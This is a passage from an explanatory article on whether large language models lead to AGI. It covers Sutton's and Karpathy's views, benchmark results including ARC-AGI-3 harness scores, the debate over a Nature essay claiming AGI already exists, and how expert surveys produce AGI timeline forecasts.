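Karpathy thought the problem was difficult but solvable, and guessed that fixing it and the other weaknesses of agents would take about a decade. Sutton thinks that fixing it means giving up on LLMs. In a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, Patel pressed him on why.

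Sutton argues that a system needs a goal to learn from experience, because otherwise it can't tell whether what it did was right. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. An LLM learns what people tend to say in a given situation, and nothing that happens after it responds can show that it said the wrong thing. Sutton accepts that an LLM can answer a question about how someone will probably respond, but he says it won't be surprised by a different response, in the sense that its parameters won't change. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs, and thinks this would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

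Patel suggested that LLMs could first learn to imitate people and then improve through reinforcement learning. Once an LLM can make reasonable attempts, he argued, some of them succeed, and reinforcement learning can reward those. Sutton replied that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add a scalable method later. In practice, he said, they get attached to the human knowledge and lose to people who started with the scalable method.

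They also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thinks children learn much of what they know by copying. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out from scratch how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, so a young hunter has to imitate the elders first. Sutton accepts that people imitate but calls it a small addition to the trial and error that all animals share. He believes somebody who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

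Karpathy disagrees with him about animals. A zebra can run within minutes of being born, so the ability must come from evolution rather than trial and error. Developers can't rerun evolution, so Karpathy sees training on internet text as a crude substitute that gives a system a useful starting point. He learned this partly from working on Universe, a failed OpenAI project in which agents were supposed to learn to use websites with a keyboard and mouse. The agents pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward, so they had little to learn from. Agents that use computers today work because they start from an LLM.

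Sutton has not moved toward LLMs since. His 2019 essay recommended search and learning and didn't mention language models, so R&D World overstates the change when it says that he "publicly reversed course" on them. It also quotes a message in which he praised Marcus for making the case against LLMs early.

Karpathy's view of agents has changed a lot. In October 2025 he said that they didn't work. Dr. Web's *„Größte Veränderung in zwei Jahrzehnten* reports that in November he was still writing 80 percent of his code by hand, and that by January 2026 agents were writing 80 percent of it. He still complained that they made wrong assumptions without asking, wrote a thousand lines where a hundred would do, and changed code he hadn't asked them to touch. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years* reports that by October 2026 he was saying the most advanced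 agents could do in weeks what had taken some of the industry's most experienced people years. Agents became very useful to him much faster than he had expected, even without learning on the job.

### Mathematics and research

Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems, and its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected set of 43 problems. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, but the corrections could not account for most of the rise.

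This is evidence against the idea that LLM-based systems can only repeat what is in their training data. It is weaker evidence against Sutton's view, since he had told Patel a year earlier that mathematics was a special case. A mathematical problem comes with the goal of finding a proof, and a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions without observing anything. By contrast, he thinks a system has to learn the consequences of acting in the world from the world itself.

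Evidence from other kinds of research fits his distinction fairly well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results, though two cases can't establish much. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued more broadly in September 2026 that OpenAI's models had made little progress on tests taken from real research work, even while their benchmark scores rose sharply. Developers have much less to train on for this kind of work because nobody can quickly check whether an experiment was worth doing, whereas a program can check a proof in seconds.

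There is a similar gap between LLMs' benchmark scores and their usefulness in ordinary work. Karpathy says that most professionals still see only a modest benefit from LLMs. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference, argues that an agent's usefulness in practice depends on more than its capability, and that people are wrong to conclude from rising benchmark scores that agents are about to take their jobs. A critic of LLMs can cite this gap as evidence that the benchmarks miss something important. But new technologies usually take years to change how people work, so slow adoption doesn't show that a technology is a dead end.

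Supporters have made bad predictions as well. Kahn reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in January 2026 that AI models would do all the work of software developers within a year. Todd finds that company leaders have been somewhat too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months has tended to take six to eighteen months. Nearly everyone else whose forecasts he checked, including AI researchers, underestimated progress.

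### How both sides can claim to be right

The systems that achieved these results differ from GPT-3 in more than size, because developers added reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning, tools and ways to store notes. Marcus can say that a chatbot that writes and runs a program to do arithmetic is the kind of hybrid he recommended. Chollet can say that search over chains of reasoning solved his puzzles, and Sutton can say that the biggest recent gains came from reinforcement learning. Supporters can say that all these systems are still built around an LLM, and that none of the additions worked nearly as well without one.

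Some researchers have concluded that both are right. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and the time from 2026 another age of research. He thinks scaling up a hundredfold would make models better without transforming them. Patel came to a similar view after interviewing Sutton. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but didn't lead civilisation to a dead end. He expects LLMs to reach AGI first and then build successors that learn in the way Sutton describes.

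This compromise is probably the best description of what has happened so far, but it also makes it hard to show that either side is wrong. If the next advance comes from a new kind of memory attached to an LLM, critics will say that LLMs needed something new, and supporters will say that LLMs were the foundation. To avoid this, both sides would have to agree in advance on what evidence would count against their views.

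A developer could test the sufficiency claim by taking a complete method from one date, including the reinforcement learning and the tools, and using it with a hundred times the computing power. Marcus would be wrong about scaling if the larger system stopped failing at short and easy tasks, and right if it got better at what it already did well but kept failing in the same places. Companies rarely run this experiment, because they change the method and the scale together.

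Researchers could test the dispute over continual learning fairly directly by giving an LLM-based agent a real job for six months, with fixed parameters and a file for notes, and comparing it with a new employee. A good employee makes far fewer mistakes in the sixth month than in the first, including in situations that nobody wrote down. If the agent improved as much, notes would be enough and Sutton's objection would fail. If it stayed at the level of a well-briefed beginner, it would lack an ability that neither tools nor notes can replace.

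Neither experiment would show whether LLMs were a step toward AGI. The best evidence on that question would come from an agent that learned mainly from its own experience, with little or no human text, and matched LLM-based systems across a wide range of work. Something like this has happened once, in the game of Go. The first version of DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by 100 games to none. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play millions of games and learn something from each. Most human work has neither, and nobody has built an agent that learns it without starting from what people have written.

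## Do some researchers think AGI already exists?

Some do. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 23 of the 103 respondents (22.3 percent) said that AGI already exists. Even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from a seventh to nearly a third. Playtech reports that another 24.3 percent of respondents expected AGI within two years, and that only four people (3.9 percent) thought nobody could ever build it. Only about six respondents said that superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human experts, already exists, so at least 17 of the 23 must have meant something more modest by AGI.

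People who think AGI has arrived disagree about when it did. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that it came with the first language models, which were barely articulate but already general. In their 2023 Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, he and Norvig compared those models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run many kinds of program. *AGI is Here*, a forum post from February 2026, identifies that month's Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 as the first AGIs, because they could do what its author, in 2018, would have expected of AGI.

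### The argument from human standards

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful case that AGI already exists. It is a commentary in Nature by four scholars at the University of California San Diego, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. Their main idea is that we shouldn't demand more of a machine than of a person.

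1. A system is generally intelligent if its abilities are broad and deep enough, and people are the clearest examples of what is enough.
2. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, so we should judge machines in the same way.
3. What current LLMs say and do shows at least as much breadth and depth as we expect of a person.
4. Current LLMs are therefore generally intelligent.

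Breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in them. A pocket calculator has depth without breadth. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary but think we can recognise clear cases without one.

According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, the essay argues that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, because experts make mistakes in their own fields, or universal ability, because nobody can do every cognitive task. It also doesn't have to work like a human brain or exceed one. The essay then sorts the evidence into three levels.

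| Level | Evidence | Do current LLMs reach it, according to the essay? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed |

Johnson cites a March 2025 study as evidence on the first level. Judges in the study took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they correctly identified the actual humans. Most people never reach the second level, and we still consider them intelligent.

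### Can behaviour show intelligence?

Critics have mostly objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible typed conversation. A program that looked up its replies in the table would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligence can't just mean producing the right behaviour.

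An LLM can't be a table like that. If a message is 20 tokens long and each token could be any of 50,000, there are about 10^94 possible messages, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A network with a trillion parameters must produce its replies some other way. Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant, because if one unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, a smaller one might too. He is right that behaviour can't define intelligence, but an imaginary exception doesn't stop behaviour from being good evidence of intelligence, which is all Chen and colleagues need.

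Maudlin has a better argument about evidence. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell you that something is fruit. If you learned that a large team had spent years making things that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. We know that engineers built LLMs and trained them on human writing, and he thinks taking this into account isn't bias.

Vannacci (2026) takes this further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter published in Nature that April. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do. We already have another explanation for what LLMs do, he says, since engineers designed them to predict tokens by statistical optimisation. He would accept that a machine has general intelligence only if its known mechanism couldn't fully explain its behaviour.

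It's hard to see how any computer could meet this standard, since everything a computer does follows from its mechanism. Knowing how developers trained a network also doesn't explain how it proves a theorem, just as knowing that natural selection produced the human brain doesn't explain how a mathematician thinks. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the essay, told Johnson that the field doesn't understand why it succeeded in building such capable systems. If neuroscientists explained the brain completely, Vannacci's standard would seem to count against people too. He could reply that people are intelligent by definition because the concept comes from them, but then they would count as intelligent whether or not their behavior had another explanation.

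Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the tests are circular, because developers optimise LLMs to produce text that looks thoughtful, which makes such text poor evidence of thought. He would say that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law. This is a good objection to the Turing test, because training rewards something close to sounding like a person, but it is weaker against tests in mathematics, where a proof that only looks correct is worthless. Salvaggio also accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

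Of the replies, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* relies most on experiments. In this longer version of their letter to Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In 1964, for example, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons succeeded even with photographs they had never seen, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

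They also describe an experiment in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The two groups often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. This is a good reason to doubt that the models were judging as people do. But because the difference is in behaviour, it supports testing LLMs on more kinds of cases rather than giving up on behaviour as evidence.

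### What can a general intelligence do without?

Chen and colleagues answer several other objections by arguing that people have traits that intelligence doesn't require, such as a body. They point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio.

Two commenters on Daily Nous disagree. Daniel Story notes that the essay starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body, so the alien might be intelligent without meeting the definition. Will Conner thinks the essay misses why people care about bodies, which is that a general intelligence has to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Hawking did that all his life. *Elephants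 Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), by a robotics group at Brown University, similarly questions whether fluent language is enough for intelligence. LLM-based agents partly meet Conner's requirement. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the code is responding to feedback, though its surroundings are much simpler than a kitchen.

The essay also denies that intelligence requires goals of one's own. It compares LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, who answered only when asked. Conner objects that a general intelligence may well have to form new goals in new situations, and that the essay hardly argues against this. The point matters in practice because a good employee notices problems that nobody assigned to her. But most people would still consider a brilliant adviser intelligent if she spoke only when spoken to, so Conner would need to explain why "general" intelligence is different.

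Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that LLMs invent facts by pointing out that people have false memories and biases too. Elisa Freschi, another philosopher, answers that LLMs make completely different mistakes from people. Another commenter suggests testing this by checking whether an LLM makes more mistakes where it states less confidence. A philosophy professor can tell you roughly which topics she is unsure about, and her mistakes will probably be concentrated there. If an LLM's mistakes are unrelated to its stated confidence, comparing them to ordinary human error is misleading.

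LLMs also need vastly more text than a child hears. The essay answers that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. The two are equally skilled at chess, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI for decades, agrees with Chollet. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better.

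A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) says it is unfair to compare LLMs with people because LLMs have so much more data and energy. He likens it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. But an airliner also burns far more energy than a bird, and it still flies. Large resources count against an LLM only if intelligence has to be efficient.

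Some critics reject the question. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the essay, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of abilities, so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) instead argues that AGI is impossible because it would require modelling a kind of system that mathematics can't adequately represent. Chen and colleagues would presumably reply that a machine doesn't need to copy the human mind to be intelligent.

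### Are LLMs broad and deep enough?

Someone could accept the essay's standard and still think LLMs fall short of it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that benchmark scores overstate what models can do, because developers increasingly train on the benchmarks or on similar material. They cite medical studies in which models kept answering correctly after researchers removed information the models should have needed, but became unreliable after small changes to the test. This suggests the models had partly learned patterns in the test instead of the medicine.

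In a related argument, *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists structural requirements for general intelligence and points out that existing benchmarks don't cover all of them, so higher scores can't show that a model meets every requirement.

There is other evidence of shallowness. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) talked the models they tested out of basic factual commitments, though some newer models held out longer. Brian Leiter, the law professor who runs Leiter Reports, says LLMs decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because they learn from written opinions, which leave out some of the reasons behind judges' decisions.

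Quattrociocchi and colleagues also use economic evidence, including an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. This is weak evidence about intelligence, because a brilliant person who lives as a hermit adds nothing to productivity. Chen and colleagues say that profitability may result from intelligence but is not part of it.

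A more serious problem for the essay is that LLMs struggle with long chains of work and need people to set tasks, check results and correct mistakes. The essay's second level includes olympiad medals and PhD-level problem solving, which mostly involve tasks that a person finishes in hours. These results show depth on tasks of that length, but a person's competence also includes running a project for a year and getting better at it.

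### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Greg Brockman, its president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), he said that people may look back on this period as the time AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

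According to The Next Web (2026), Huang's post was a reply to Chase Lochmiller, whose company had built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang went on to say that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way.

Brockman's company sells the model and Huang's sells the chips, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to want evidence that others can check. Neither man stated a definition or a test. Huang had made a similar claim on a podcast in March. Fortune (2026) reports that days before the podcast came out, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which proposes comparing AI systems with people on ten mental faculties. Huang could have used that test or one of several others.

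Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and that a company was trying to take over a scientific question by decree.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, made a milder criticism. He told Musser that Astra saves him time but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is a weak objection by the standard of the Nature essay, which requires only abilities that people have.

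### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The best independent evidence about Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of interactive games on which every model had scored below one percent in March. The model has to explore unfamiliar games, work out the rules and goals, and plan its actions without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, which are programs that show the model the state of the game and pass its moves back.

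| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for | Any company's model | OpenAI's way of managing context |
| What the model keeps between requests | Notes it chooses to write | Its hidden reasoning, with long conversations compressed |
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the run | $26,000 | $19,000 |

An LLM begins each request with only what the software puts in its input. Suppose it tries a red switch, sees a door open, and reasons that red switches open doors while blue ones close them. With the standard harness, it loses any part of that reasoning it didn't put in its notes and may have to work it out again. The adapter keeps the reasoning so the model can build on it, which is why the better run also cost less.

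Memory made a bigger difference than extra reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and its reasoning setting turned off, 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness with reasoning at maximum.

But the headline goes too far in crediting the harness alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8 percent on the standard harness, and Astra did about eight times as well under the same conditions. Many news reports compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, but those scores came from different harnesses. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard harness understated Sol's ability, and reported that keeping the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations tripled its score. Tripling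 7.8 percent would give only about 23 percent, so Astra must be a much better player as well as having a better memory.

The 62.7 percent figure is fairer for comparing different companies' models. But there is a good case for using the 99.9 percent figure to judge what Astra can do in a product that keeps its reasoning, because the adapter's features aren't specific to these games and human players also remember what they were just thinking.

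ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. Astra wrote down each game's workings as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. These results count against the claim that LLMs can't build world models or handle unfamiliar problems. On its launch page, OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as calling Astra a "meaningful step change" in how well and how efficiently models learn new environments.

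Information Age reports that ARC Prize nevertheless told the public, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the magazine that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of AGI, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems, and leaves out many others. A game with fixed rules can't show whether a model would remember a client from last year or calm an angry one. Success at such games removes only one reason to doubt that a system is AGI, though failure at games that ordinary people can play is good evidence that it isn't. Solving one benchmark also wouldn't meet Chollet's own test for AGI, which requires that nobody can devise another.

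### How Astra does on other tests

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and nobody had directly tried Astra on several of these tests. For instance, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. The scores it found for Astra are uneven, and OpenAI reported most of them.

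| Benchmark | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

These percentages alone don't show whether Astra is at human level. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions from dozens of subjects, and almost any individual would score far below 57 percent. On a test of routine office tasks, the same score might be unacceptably low for an employee. To apply the Nature essay's standard, researchers would need people's scores on the same tasks.

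The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's abilities. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced it, and Astra only helped formalise and check it.

In his response to Huang, Marcus pointed to a test that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up for a bet. Completing at least eight of its ten tasks would be strong evidence that a system is general. The tasks include writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Probably no human could do eight of them, so Chen and colleagues would call it a test for superintelligence. Marcus has also put his name to the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is much closer to the standard in the Nature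 essay, although a system must be able to keep learning to meet it fully.

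## When do researchers expect AGI?

Researchers' combined forecasts mostly fall in the 2040s, but rewording the question can shift the date by half a century. In AI Impacts' latest survey, from December 2024, respondents collectively gave a 50 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible by 2042. HLMI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

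These dates are only indirect evidence of what researchers think about language models, because someone who expects a better method soon will also give an early date.

### How the dates have moved

Katja Grace has led the AI Impacts survey four times. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that its questions were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. A 2019 follow-up by another group used a different definition of HLMI, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), so its dates don't belong in the same series. The table combines figures from Grace and colleagues with those Portfolio reports for the latest round. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which machines could take over every occupation.

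| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey, probably because of rounding.)

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included the release of GPT-3. It then moved by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during that time.

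In 2023 AI Impacts also invited authors from four more venues, but this doesn't explain the shift, because the 58 percent of respondents who had published at the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the rest. The shift is also unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who had named a year for each probability, and got a p-value of 0.0001. If opinion hadn't moved, a difference at least that large would turn up in about one in 10,000 surveys.

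The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier over the same period, a much larger shift than HLMI's, but the expected wait fell by roughly a third for both. It went from 38 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for FAOL.

Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. On average, the date by which respondents gave a task a 50 percent chance of being feasible moved one year earlier, though for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Respondents already expected most of these tasks to be feasible within about a decade, so the dates had less room to move.

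The combined forecast also hides a lot of uncertainty. The 2023 respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047 and a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027, only four years after the survey. The larger sample in 2023 gave a more precise estimate of the average opinion, but individual opinions still varied widely and hadn't converged.

### How AI Impacts calculates a date

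The published date is calculated, and possibly no respondent gave it. Each respondent supplies three pairs, each a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's pairs, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

They use gamma distributions, a family of curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and rise toward 100 percent. Two adjustable numbers determine how soon and how steeply a curve rises. Because each person gives three pairs, the best-fitting curve usually comes close to all three without passing through every one.

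Suppose there are only two respondents. Anna gives a 10 percent chance of HLMI within 1.5 years, 50 percent within 10 years and 90 percent within 33 years. Ben is ten times slower on every point, with 15, 100 and 330 years. Their answers fit the simplest kind of gamma curve almost perfectly. The probability that HLMI has arrived after t years is

1 − 2^(−t/h)

where h is the number of years the person needs to reach 50 percent, which is 10 for Anna and 100 for Ben.

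| Years from now | Anna (%) | Ben (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 7 | 28 |
| 26 | 84 | 16 | 50 |
| 50 | 97 | 29 | 63 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 50 | 75 |

The combined forecast is 26 years, which neither of them gave as their 50 percent date. It is much earlier than 55 years, the average of their two dates. If Ben changed his 100 years to 1,000, the combined forecast would move only to 49 years, while the average of the two dates would rise to 505. Averaging the curves therefore stops a few extremely late answers from dominating the result.

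Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting the curves and combining them involve judgement calls. Choosing gamma curves, for example, means that every respondent's curve eventually approaches 100 percent, even if the respondent sees a 20 percent chance that machines will never do every task.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

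AI Impacts asks some respondents to name years and others to estimate probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The choice of question shouldn't affect the forecasts, because both groups are describing the same kind of curve.

Researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, those asked to name years gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50 percent chance of arriving within 17 years, while those asked to estimate probabilities gave it a 50 percent chance within 34. The published estimate of 24 years combines the two groups. Grace and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

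They don't explain the difference. Perhaps people asked for the year when the chance reaches 50 percent pick one that feels near enough to imagine, while people asked for the chance "within 20 years" cautiously choose a low number. The 17-year difference caused by the question's format is larger than the 13-year change between the two surveys. The change still seems real, since AI Impacts used both formats each time, and even the later of the two dates in 2023 was earlier than the combined date from 2022.

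### Why tasks and occupations get different dates

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger. It was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see why there would still be occupations they couldn't do half a century later.

No respondent contradicted themselves, because some answered about HLMI and others about FAOL, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. But AI Impacts splits its respondents at random, so it's very unlikely that the optimists ended up in one group and the pessimists in the other.

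Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap, but they mention several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone worried about a war or a financial collapse could therefore have given a later date for FAOL. This probably explains some of the gap, but respondents would have to consider disaster very likely for that worry to add 69 years.

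Before the FAOL question, respondents also had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen. So they had a difficult case in mind, such as a trial judge or a kindergarten teacher, when they answered about all occupations. Respondents asked about "every task" had no such reminder and may have pictured a typical task instead of the hardest one.

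Respondents may also see the two ideas as less closely connected than their definitions suggest. Someone listing a nurse's tasks from memory could easily include taking blood pressure and filling in charts but leave out noticing that a patient is frightened and deciding what to do first. "Full automation of labor" may also make people think about unions and laws, even though AI Impacts told everyone to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

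The 2023 survey also estimated the date in a third way. Respondents said how far their own area of AI had come toward human level since they started working in it, and Grace and colleagues projected that pace forward. For example, if an area had covered half the distance in ten years, it would need ten more. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. This slightly favors the earlier date. However, each projection covers only one area, and a machine that can do every task requires even the slowest area to reach human level.

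The HLMI and FAOL dates can't both be right. The direction of change since 2022 is more trustworthy than either date, because both dates have moved earlier in each round. The direction was less consistent between 2016 and 2022, when the FAOL date moved 28 years later and the HLMI date barely changed.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answers new questions every month. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, as well as "superforecasters", who have unusually good forecasting records. In the April and May 2026 round, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

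Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI exists. Someone who held both median views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 percent, or 40 percent, and would reach 50 percent only at a later date. Quoting 2050 without the condition is misleading.

The panel's standard for AGI excludes mainly physical occupations, which should make it easier to meet than HLMI, but its experts gave a later date than AI Impacts' respondents did more than a year earlier. The later date doesn't show that AI researchers have become more cautious, because the panel includes many people who don't do AI research and the two organizations calculate their dates differently.

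An earlier paper on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of how much its members disagree. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous mathematical problem with a $1 million prize) by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more and another quarter at 30 percent or less. Across all the questions, about half of the variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

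### Forecasts of much earlier dates

Other groups expect AGI far sooner. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, about 47 percent of respondents said AGI already existed or would arrive within two years. Playtech reports that another 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected AGI around 2030, though this is a rough figure because the poll had only 103 respondents. Grace and colleagues note that on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, the median date for AGI moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025.

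Some of the forecasts that predict AGI soonest depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same with less human involvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario "AI 2027", as saying the resulting explosion in capability now seems likely to happen in 2027 after all.

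The most influential new evidence, according to Mother Jones, is a METR report published on 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. They measured speed by scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

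If HLMI were 16 years away at the old pace of progress, it would be eight years away at twice that pace, and closer still if the pace kept rising. But this assumes that progress on well-specified tests is progress toward doing every task, which many critics of language models dispute.

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers about a similar feedback loop, in which technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years once AI does nearly all research and development. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Yet in 2023 the median respondent saw only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60 percent chance within 30 years. The question places the speed-up after HLMI, whereas Kokotajlo and others now expect it before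 HLMI. A researcher who hadn't considered an earlier speed-up would have given a later date for HLMI than one who had.

Forecasting models that don't rely directly on expert opinion give an even wider range of dates. Grace and colleagues cite 2052 for one that compares the computing power needed to train an AI with estimates based on biology, 2064 for one based on simulating a whole human brain, and a date after 3000 for one based on how often major insights occur.

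### How accurate have the forecasts been?

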